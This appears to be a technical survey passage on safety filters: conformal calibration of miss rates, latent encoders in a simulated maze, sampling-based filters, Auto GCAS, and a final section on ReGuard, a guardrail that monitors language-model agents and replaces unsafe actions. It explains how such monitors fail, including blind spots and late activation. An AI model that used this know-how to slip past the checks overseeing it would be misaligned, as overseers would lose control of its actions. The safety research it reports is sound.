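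With n calibration hazards and a tolerated miss rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ·(n + 1) rounded down. Since k must be at least 1, a miss rate of 2% requires at least 49 hazards, and 0.2% requires at least 499. Refusals add no risk as long as the backup policy keeps the system in the recoverable set. A system that starts a step in that set therefore has a probability of at most δ of leaving it during the step.

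The calibration itself adds little caution. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, note that the actual miss rate is at most 1/(n + 1) below the tolerated rate if no scores tie, where n is the number of hazards used for calibration. But that actual rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 598 hazards and a tolerance of 2%, the rate for a single set usually lies between about 1% and 3%.

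The guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier refuses more safe actions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* with a system that warns when a robot gripper is about to fail. They used a neural network's estimate of success as the score. With a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the system gave false alarms for 11% of good grasps. With a tolerated miss rate of 10%, that fell to 4%. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but false alarms rose to between 90 and 95% of good grasps.

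A shortage of calibration data also leads to refusals. Luo and colleagues proved that a rule based only on the ranking of scores must refuse at least 1 − (n + 1)·δ of the safe actions to guarantee a miss rate of δ, where n is the number of hazards in the calibration data. With 19 hazards and a δ of 2%, the rule must refuse at least 60% of safe actions, even if the classifier is perfect. With 49 hazards, this minimum falls to zero.

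### Situations the filter cannot tell apart

An encoder can map a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same latent. Any monitor that uses only the latent and the actions, including the filter, then has to treat the two situations alike. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which the world model predicts every latent perfectly while a hidden quantity grows and pushes the system further and further outside the safe set. If the hidden quantity settles on its own, a fixed extra margin can restore safety, but it makes the filter more cautious.

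In recorded data, two latents are almost never exactly equal. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore group similar latents and similar actions into *cells*. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose the data contain 100 safe actions and 20 hazards:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 18 |

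A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in C and D to accept no hazard, and this includes 30 safe actions. Refusing only these two cells is enough, so the minimum share of safe actions refused is exactly the overlap, 30%. The general proof uses the same count for any number of cells.

The designer can reduce these refusals by allowing the filter to miss two of the 20 hazards. The filter can then accept cell C, and refusals fall to 10%. Alternatively, a better encoder might split C into one cell with 19 safe actions and no hazards and another with one safe action and two hazards. Refusals then fall to 11%, and the filter still accepts no hazards.

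Some filters can reject fewer safe actions than the overlap implies, because a trained classifier can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell. A single hazard is enough to mark a whole cell as unsafe, so more data tends to raise the overlap and smaller cells tend to lower it. The overlap is useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells.

### A ball in a maze

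Mootz and colleagues tested the filters in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Each run has a block in a random place. The block appears in the camera images but not in the sensor readings, which give only the ball's position and velocity. An action consists of five pushes, and the backup policy brakes the ball. If the five pushes or the subsequent braking bring the ball into contact with the block or a wall, the action is a hazard.

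The comparison covers three ways of using the safety labels:

- The *planner latent* comes from a world model trained without them. Only the classifier on top learns from the labels.
- The *jointly trained latent* comes from a world model that also learns to predict the labels.
- The *safety encoder* is a separate network that learns only from the labels and leaves the world model unchanged.

With 100 groups of latents and nine groups of actions, the overlap was 96 to 97% for the planner latent, 94 to 96% for the jointly trained latent and 44 to 46% for the safety encoder. Mootz and colleagues then trained the same small classifier on each latent and on two reference inputs that bypass the encoders: the ball's position and velocity alone, and the full state, which includes the block's position. The table shows the percentage of safe actions in the test data that each filter rejected.

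| Tolerated miss rate | Ball's position and velocity | Full state | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 84.0 | 60.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 28.0 |
| 0.5% | 78.0 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 24.7 |
| 1% | 69.2 | 37.7 | 40.2 | 42.7 | 20.5 |
| 2% | 55.6 | 25.9 | 30.2 | 31.8 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 36.5 | 16.3 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 11.4 |
| 10% | 19.9 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 7.2 |
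| 20% | 8.2 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

A stricter guarantee makes the filter refuse more safe actions in every column, but the increase varies greatly. Lowering the miss rate from 2% to 0.2% raises the refusal rate by 12 percentage points with the safety encoder and by 37 with the planner latent. At a miss rate of 20%, the choice of encoder makes little difference.

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter at a tolerated miss rate of 2%. Of 150 runs, 109 had a goal the ball could reach without passing the block. The table's first two columns of figures are percentages of those 109 runs, and the contacts are percentages of all 150. "Stopped" means the ball had reached neither the goal nor an obstacle after 60 actions.

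| Filter | Goal reached | Stopped | Wall contact | Block contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 0 | 37 | 11 |
| Full state | 74 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Planner latent | 39 | 61 | 1 | 3 |
| Jointly trained latent | 32 | 68 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety encoder | 72 | 22 | 6 | 1 |

The safety encoder removed most contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. The planner latent cut the number of goals reached almost in half, although its filter refused only 30% of the safe actions in the test data.

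The safety encoder's filter had more wall contacts than the other filters, and the guarantee doesn't rule this out. The guarantee limits the chance of accepting each hazard, so the chance of accepting at least one rises as the planner proposes more. With ten independent hazards and a miss rate of 2%, that chance is 18%. The calibration hazards also came from random actions, not from the planner, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs.

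All these results come from one maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues trained only one network for the planner latent and one for the jointly trained latent, so the figures for both might change with another training run. The gap in goals reached is too large to be chance variation between 109 runs, but we can't tell from this experiment how large it would be for another robot.

### Why the full state led to more refusals

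The full state determines exactly what will happen in this noise-free simulation, so a perfect classifier would accept every safe action and reject every hazard. But at the strictest setting, the real classifier refused 60% of the safe actions, while the safety encoder refused 28%.

The difference is how easily a small network can use the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Processing can therefore make information more usable without adding any. A classifier given the full state has to learn to predict when a moving ball will hit a wall or the block. The safety encoder has already learned features that help with this prediction, so a classifier given those features only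 has to combine them.

The result for the planner latent supports the same conclusion. At a miss rate of 2%, it led to 30% refusals, compared with 56% for the ball's position and velocity, although it holds almost no information about the block either.

Two details of the experiment probably made the filter refuse more safe actions at the strictest settings. At 0.2%, the threshold is the lowest score among 598 hazards, so one badly misjudged hazard can lead the filter to refuse many safe actions. Some misjudgements were likely because Mootz and colleagues trained all the networks on earlier labels that ignored contacts during the pushes, then tested them on labels that counted these contacts.

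The full-state filter also did better with the planner than its refusals of random actions would suggest. It braked at least once in 50% of the runs with a reachable goal, compared with 57% for the safety encoder's filter. The planner comparison doesn't exactly match the one on random actions, because the safety encoder's filter used a different classifier in the planner runs, which refused 19% of the safe test actions instead of 16%. Still, how often a filter refuses random actions only roughly predicts how much it will hinder a planner.

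### A good average can hide a blind spot

At a tolerated miss rate of 2%, the planner latent's filter missed 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The overall rate is much lower because most hazards involved only the walls. For example, if one hazard in ten involved the block, missing 15.3% of those and 0.3% of the others would give an average miss rate of 1.8%. The safety encoder's filter missed 2.9% of the block hazards.

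To check that the encoder was responsible, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, with an action that was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter using the planner latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in both scenes for 484 pairs and accepting it in both for 116. The filter using the safety encoder judged both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs. Both encoders receive images that show the block, but a world model can learn to predict its own next latent well without recording everything that matters for safety.

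*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) explains that an average guarantee allows large differences between groups. No method can guarantee the same rate in every individual situation without further assumptions, but a designer can get a guarantee for each of several chosen groups. For the maze, the designer would calibrate one threshold on wall hazards and another on block hazards. The filter can't tell which kind of hazard it faces, but always using the lower threshold keeps both miss rates within the limit.

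Separate thresholds require enough data for every group. At a miss rate of 5%, each group must have at least 19 calibration points, as *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) notes, and at 2% it must have 49. Separate thresholds would also make the planner latent's filter refuse even more safe actions, since it can avoid block hazards only by refusing similar actions wherever the block might be. The safety encoder's filter would need a much smaller correction.

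Calibration can't protect against a kind of hazard missing from the calibration data. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tested a warning system for a simulated drone that could hit pillars on either side of a room. When the calibration data included collisions on both sides, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5%, even if collisions on one side later became much more common. When the data covered only one side, the miss rate rose sharply as collisions on the other side became more frequent.

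### A limit on unnecessary overrides

Conformal calibration limits how often a filter accepts hazardous actions but not how often it refuses safe ones. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, set a limit on these refusals. Their filter simulates the nominal action for one step, then tries N random plans starting from the resulting state. If at least one plan is safe, the filter accepts the action and stores the safest plan as a backup. Otherwise it follows the backup it stored earlier.

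If the model is exact, the number of plans the filter checks doesn't affect safety, because the filter accepts an action only after finding a safe plan that ends in a terminal set. But if it checks too few plans, it may miss a safe continuation and override the action unnecessarily.

Park and colleagues call a filter *ε-restrictive* if it overrides an action only when a randomly drawn plan would be safe with a probability of at most ε. If more than a share ε of the possible plans are safe, the chance that all N draws are unsafe is less than

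(1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 10%, 44 plans bring this chance below 1%. Park and colleagues use a general theorem that requires

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1),

where β is the accepted chance that the limit fails. They choose β = 10⁻¹⁶, which gives 757 plans for ε = 10%. The direct calculation gives 350. In both formulas, reducing ε by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many plans.

The guarantee depends on how the filter samples its plans. A filter that searches for escape routes only on the left can satisfy the guarantee and still miss an easy route on the right. Park and colleagues compared two sampling methods for a robot among obstacles. One concentrates plans around a single route, while the other keeps several groups of plans apart so that they cover different routes. They tested both on a grid of positions, with the robot moving at full speed in one direction. With 757 plans, the single-route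 filter intervened at 5,730 positions and the multi-route filter at 4,672.

Covering several routes reduced interventions by 18%, while increasing the number of plans from 379 to 7,569 reduced them by less than 4% with either method. In a full run, the robot got stuck in front of the obstacles with the single-route filter but reached its goal with the multi-route filter.

Park and colleagues also drew 100,000 further plans in each position where a filter had intervened. With 757 plans per check, at most 0.39% of these plans were safe where the multi-route filter had intervened, and at most 0.36% where the single-route filter had. Both are far below the limit of 10%, but the single-route filter looks slightly less restrictive by this measure, even though it intervened more often. They acknowledge that their limit can't serve as an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

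In a second test, a learned controller steered several vehicles through an intersection without traffic lights. Without the filter, it caused collisions in 4 of 100 cases with three vehicles and 15 of 100 with five. The filter prevented all of them, but it intervened in 8 cases with three vehicles and 38 with five. With five vehicles, it therefore intervened in 23 of the 85 cases that would have ended without a collision. The controller would have driven safely in those cases, but none of the sampled plans was safe. The filter can intervene in such cases without violating its guarantee when safe plans are rare among the possible ones.

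### Caution that better information removes

In the maze, the safety encoder's filter refused 28.0% of safe actions at a miss rate of 0.2%, while the planner latent's filter refused 30.2% at 2%. The better encoder thus made the guarantee ten times stricter without increasing refusals of safe actions. The guarantee itself requires few of these refusals, because the images and sensor readings contain nearly everything that determines whether the ball will hit something. A better classifier could therefore accept many more safe actions at the same miss rate.

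Experiments on a real robot arm support this. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Spilling rice was unsafe, but tilting the empty bottle was harmless. They calibrated two filters for a miss rate of 12%, one using only a camera and the other also using a touch sensor. Each filter let through 7 of 50 dangerous pours, but the camera-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless ones, while the filter with the touch sensor blocked 40%.

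A sensor can help even if the robot has it only during training. In another test, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter trained only on ordinary camera images lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. When Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy also trained the world model to reconstruct thermal images, the filter lifted the pan every time, using only the ordinary camera during operation. But it acted earlier and at more variable temperatures than a filter with a live thermal camera, because ordinary images don't reliably show how hot the wax is.

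The guarantee itself requires some caution that more calibration data and a better classifier can't remove. This caution remains when safe and dangerous situations look the same to every available sensor, or when chance decides whether an action ends safely. For example, if no sensor shows whether a bottle is full, the filter can prevent more spills only by refusing more harmless pours.

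## When is a cautious filter harmful, and when is it harmless?

A filter is harmless for a task if at least one of the best safe ways to do the task never triggers the filter. A perfect filter always meets this condition because it never changes a safe action. Oh and colleagues used this fact to prove that a perfect filter does not limit what a learning system can eventually achieve.

### Learning under a perfect filter

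The theorem covers a reinforcement learning algorithm whose every action passes through a perfect filter. It has three parts:

- The system stays in the viability kernel throughout training, whatever the algorithm proposes.
- An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one.
- If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then running it with the same filter earns a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

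The proof requires a perfect filter, safe starting states and bounded rewards. The dynamics, rewards and filter must also stay the same over time.

The main step compares two searches for the best action. Let W(x) be the highest return that any policy can earn from state x in the filtered environment. If r is the reward for one step and F(u) is the action the filter applies when the policy proposes u, then

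W(x) = the maximum over all proposals u of r(x, F(u)) + γ·E[W(next state)].

A perfect filter leaves safe proposals unchanged and never outputs an unsafe action, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Searching over all proposals therefore gives the same result as searching over the safe actions alone, and the best return with the filter satisfies the same equation as the best safe policy's return. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the two returns are equal.

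The learner converges because it can treat the filter as part of its environment. The algorithm's usual conditions must still hold in that combined environment, such as trying the relevant actions often enough. The filter must also stay on after training, because training doesn't penalise an unsafe proposal that the filter turns into a good action. The learned policy may therefore be dangerous without the filter.

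### The test in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal inside a walled square with four pillars, or drive fast along a circle inside the walls. The robot receives 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for the standard numerical method of finding the viability kernel. The team therefore trained a backup policy by reinforcement learning and built two approximate filters from it:

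- The *rollout filter* is a form of model predictive shielding. It simulates up to 100 steps of the backup policy and requires the robot to come safely to a stop.
- The *value filter* relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the robot is still safe.

The comparison methods were constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm for which a violation ended the run. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. The rollout filter had no violations in either task. The value filter had some, because of errors in its network, but fewer than either method without a filter.

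The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the others. On the circle task, the policy trained with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned the most, even when CPO trained for much longer. A filter can't raise the best achievable return, so the unfiltered learners had not found the best policy.

The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. Training the backup policy took another 2 million simulated steps, at least 13 times as many as training the task policy. A designer can reuse the backup policy for other tasks if the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

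### The condition for zero loss

The theorem does not cover a filter with a proximity constraint, because such a filter can't output safe actions far from the backup action. The learner finds the best policy within that limit, which may be much worse than the best safe policy. The filter of Lederer and colleagues also allows for unbounded noise, which may make every action carry some risk, and then no perfect filter exists.

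For a system without noise, a weaker condition, like the one in the proof by Yun and colleagues, can replace the perfect filter. Suppose every admissible action is safe, and the filter leaves admissible actions unchanged. Then the filter costs nothing if

some best safe policy chooses an admissible action in every state it reaches from the start.

If a best safe policy takes only admissible actions, the filter never changes them, so the policy earns its full return. No filtered policy can earn more, because all filtered policies are safe. Conversely, if a filtered policy earns as much as a best safe policy, then it is applying the actions of a best safe policy, and all of those actions are admissible.

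The condition applies only to states the policy visits. A filter can forbid nearly every action in other states without reducing the return. Blocking a single essential action can make the task fail, even if the filter allows almost everything else. If a filter would override the best policy only in rare runs, little return is lost, as in the bound for the added-risk filter.

### Two tasks for the same agents

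In the earlier example of four agents that must stay between −2 and 2, the filter's caution can be harmful or harmless. The backup policy again steers every agent towards the centre, and the proximity constraint uses exact constants and equal shares of the margin.

The filter is harmless when the task is to return to the centre as fast as possible and all agents start within 1.33 of it. Each agent then has a radius of at least 1. Full speed towards the centre never differs from the backup action by more than 1, so the filter never intervenes.

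Now suppose the agents start at the centre and each earns one point for every step it spends within 0.1 of position 1.75. This target is safe, but the proximity constraint stops the agents from getting past 1.54, so they never earn a point. The table compares their return with the return in other cases, using γ = 0.99.

| Case | Steps to reach the target zone | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe policy | 17 | 84 |
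| Four agents, backup returns to the centre | Never | 0 |
| One agent, backup returns to the centre | 17 | 84 |
| Four agents, backup stops each agent | 19 | 83 |

In the last row, the backup policy stops each agent where it is. It keeps h constant, which gives each agent a radius of 1.25·h. The agents slow down as they approach the end of the range, but they can reach the target and stay there because standing still is now the backup action.

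Changing the backup policy therefore recovers almost all of the return without changing the rule that limits deviation. But it also reduces protection against noise, because ε cannot be positive when the backup policy only keeps h constant.

### When a system can't explore or keeps retreating

The theorem's convergence result can also fail under a cautious filter. A learner with a small radius collects data only on actions close to the backup action, so it can't learn that a very different action would work better. In the extreme case, the filter always applies the backup action, as it did with the hopping robot in Goodall and Belardinelli's tests.

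But blocking actions can help exploration if those actions would only have led to crashes. Oh and colleagues suggest this is why filtered learners learned faster on the circle task, where a robot gets more reward for driving faster and unfiltered learners often hit the walls. In the goal task, the robot could often take the shortest route without coming near an obstacle, and the filter made little difference to how fast it learned.

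A filter may also trap the system in a loop. Suppose the nominal policy and the filter have no memory or randomness, and the surroundings don't change. If the backup policy returns the system to a state it has already visited, the nominal policy will propose the same action as before and the filter will override it in the same way, so the system will repeat the loop forever.

Surroundings that change in a regular cycle can have the same effect, as in the corridor where two filters kept sending a robot back to its side pocket. The robot stays safe throughout, so the problem doesn't show up in a count of violations. Training the nominal policy with the filter in place may help, because the policy can then learn to approach the obstacle differently. If the filter blocks every useful approach, only a different filter or backup policy can break the loop.

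### When people switch the filter off

A filter that supervises a person gives no protection if the person turns it off. Auto GCAS, for example, pulls a fighter jet up when it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that during its development, one pilot said pilots would probably turn the system off if it pulled up even once when no collision was imminent.

Suppose an early-acting filter would prevent 99% of crashes, but pilots switch it off for a fifth of their dangerous flying. The filter then prevents only about 79% of crashes. A filter that acts later and prevents 95% saves more pilots if they always leave it on.

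The designers of Auto GCAS put its requirements in this order:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable. It must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery.
2. *Do not interfere.* The system must not act during landings. The pilot can turn it off or choose a lower level of protection.
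3. *Prevent collisions.* The system acts when the predicted recovery path would meet the terrain, including a safety buffer. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues call this order, in which preventing collisions does not come first, critical to the system's acceptance. The requirement not to interfere with pilots led to the 1.5-second limit on early recoveries and to a mode with smaller buffers, which let pilots fly very low without setting off the system. Pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it matched their own training.

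How cautious a filter should be depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Lift designers can accept many unnecessary door openings to avoid closing the doors on someone, because passengers in a hurry can take the stairs, but an unnecessary pull-up in a fighter jet can ruin a mission.

Auto GCAS nearly meets the condition for zero loss, because pilots rarely need to fly within 1.5 seconds of an unavoidable crash. A proximity constraint with the same backup manoeuvre would be a poor choice, because with a small radius it would keep the pilot's actions close to a 5 g pull-up all the time.

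### The record of Auto GCAS

Pilots have much to gain from such a system. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that tests up to 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the tests were representative, the failure rate was below 0.2% per recovery, with 95% confidence.

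Pilots resisted the system at first but changed their minds within weeks of its introduction in 2014, according to a member of the test community in Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot*. By 2022, the Air Force credited it with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) puts the number of F-16s at 11 and quotes an estimate that 15 people are alive because of the system.

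Counting rescues requires judging what would have happened without the software. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center attributes all three F-22 recoveries to the software, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts only one as confirmed. The figures are strong evidence that the system saves lives, but they leave out unnecessary recoveries, so they don't measure how much it interferes.

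The US Navy tested a similar system for its older F/A-18 Hornets between 2023 and 2025. The system first warns the pilot and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond (Briggs, 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*). The Navy used 16 of the 64 test flights only to check for false warnings and unnecessary recoveries, over flat desert and mountains. Testers found only minor anomalies, and the Navy planned to begin installing the system in 2026. It will also install Auto GCAS on the newer Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

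### When caution is worth its cost

Even a very strict filter may block no useful actions when the system is close to danger. When the car moving at 6 m/s is exactly 3.6 m from the wall, full braking is its only safe action. A proximity constraint with a radius of zero would allow only that action, as would a perfect filter.

A strict rule is also useful if the alternative is no rule, as when the proximity constraint replaces a worst-case rule that has no solution.

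Inaccurate models are another reason for caution. In the Safety Gymnasium tests, the value filter accepted some dangerous actions because its neural network was wrong, even though Oh and colleagues had added a safety margin. They chose the margin for each task by trying several values and comparing return and violations. A larger margin would probably have blocked more dangerous actions, but also more safe ones. If a designer can't check a model's predictions, a rule that keeps the system near familiar behaviour may be the better choice, provided the backup policy is reliable.

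### Filters that act too late

Many filters meant to restrict the controller as little as possible check only whether the current state is in the viability kernel. They are safe in theory because the theory assumes they can react at any instant. A real filter acts at intervals, so the system may leave the kernel between checks.

Suppose the car is 3.7 m from the wall at 6 m/s and the filter acts ten times a second. The car needs 3.6 m to stop, so the filter lets it coast. At the next check, the car is still moving at 6 m/s but is only 3.1 m from the wall. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at 2.2 m/s.

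Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, proposes starting the backup policy earlier. The method finds every state from which the worst possible control and disturbance could push the system out of the kernel before the next check. The filter intervenes as soon as the system enters one of these states.

Borquez simulated a small robot moving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles. The robot's nominal controller ignored the obstacles. The table shows how many of 100 runs stayed safe.

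| Time between updates (s) | Original filter | Earlier activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 86 |

Earlier activation prevented most but not all of the failures. The proof assumes that the backup policy can keep the robot safe from any state in the kernel. But Borquez calculated the kernel for a backup policy that can change the steering at any instant, while the simulated one had to hold each command until the next update. Some of the remaining failures may also come from numerical error. In the failed runs, the robot typically went 6 to 16 mm into an obstacle, which is less than the 20 mm spacing of the grid used to calculate the kernel.

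Surprisingly, the new filter was safest with the longest interval. Borquez's likely explanation is that the margin grows with the interval and is sized for a controller that steers towards danger as hard as it can. The actual controller was less extreme, so part of the margin could absorb other errors. The experiment measured only safety, not how much the earlier interventions slowed the robot down.

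Some of this caution is unnecessary if the filter takes the proposed action into account. For the car at 6 m/s, the worst action before the next check is to accelerate at 5 m/s². A filter that allows for this has to start braking when the car is less than 4.85 m from the wall. If it instead simulates the proposed action, which is to coast, it can wait until the car is less than 4.2 m away. The perfect filter in the theorem also tests where the proposed action leads, so it doesn't act too late as long as its model is exact.

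### A guardrail that replaces dangerous actions

The backup policy matters just as much when the controller is a language model. Developers often add *guardrails*, programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as unsafe. Blocking works well for dangerous text, but if a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to steer can cause the crash. Refusal can't serve as the backup policy in that case because it doesn't keep the system safe.

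Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), describe ReGuard, a guardrail that substitutes a safer action. It is a small language model with 1 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to estimate

Q(u) = the smallest safety margin the system will reach if it takes action u now and the best recovery actions afterwards.

The margin might be the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. If the estimate Q is positive for the proposed action, ReGuard lets the action through. Otherwise it favours actions with a higher Q. ReGuard needs no access to the supervised model's weights, so one guardrail can protect several models.

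In the main test, a simulated car drove past obstacles at a constant speed, and each model received only a text description of the scene. The table shows the results when each system steered the car by itself.

| System | Goal reached | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

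The general-purpose models had no special training for this task and date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's best models.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise three other language models as they drove. The team compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, that stopped the run if it predicted that the next action would cause a crash. This version had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash. With it, the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

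Adding a good recovery policy to LlamaGuard didn't help much. One such policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered the whole way, but it was nearly useless as a backup. LlamaGuard checked only one step ahead, so it often switched to the backup when a crash was already unavoidable. A backup policy needs a monitor that accounts for how long recovery will take.

ReGuard erred mostly by being too permissive. It rejected only about 1% of the actions after which the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe, but it recognised just 56% of the actions after which its own recovery would fail. More caution might therefore have made it safer while also making it reject more harmless actions.

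In a shopping test, an agent could remove up to five items from a cart before an automatic checkout and had to bring the total below $50. Doing nothing would have left the user over budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems reliably.

The method needs a simulator that shows which actions lead to harm, and Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks for language-model agents don't have one. The guardrail also learns one fixed safety requirement, so a user with a different requirement would need a newly trained guardrail.

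In a final test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver, played by another language model. The share of runs that reached the goal rose from 45% to 64%, because the advice steered the driver around obstacles and the trip could continue. ReGuard intervened in 62% of time steps, which would look very intrusive by the usual measure.
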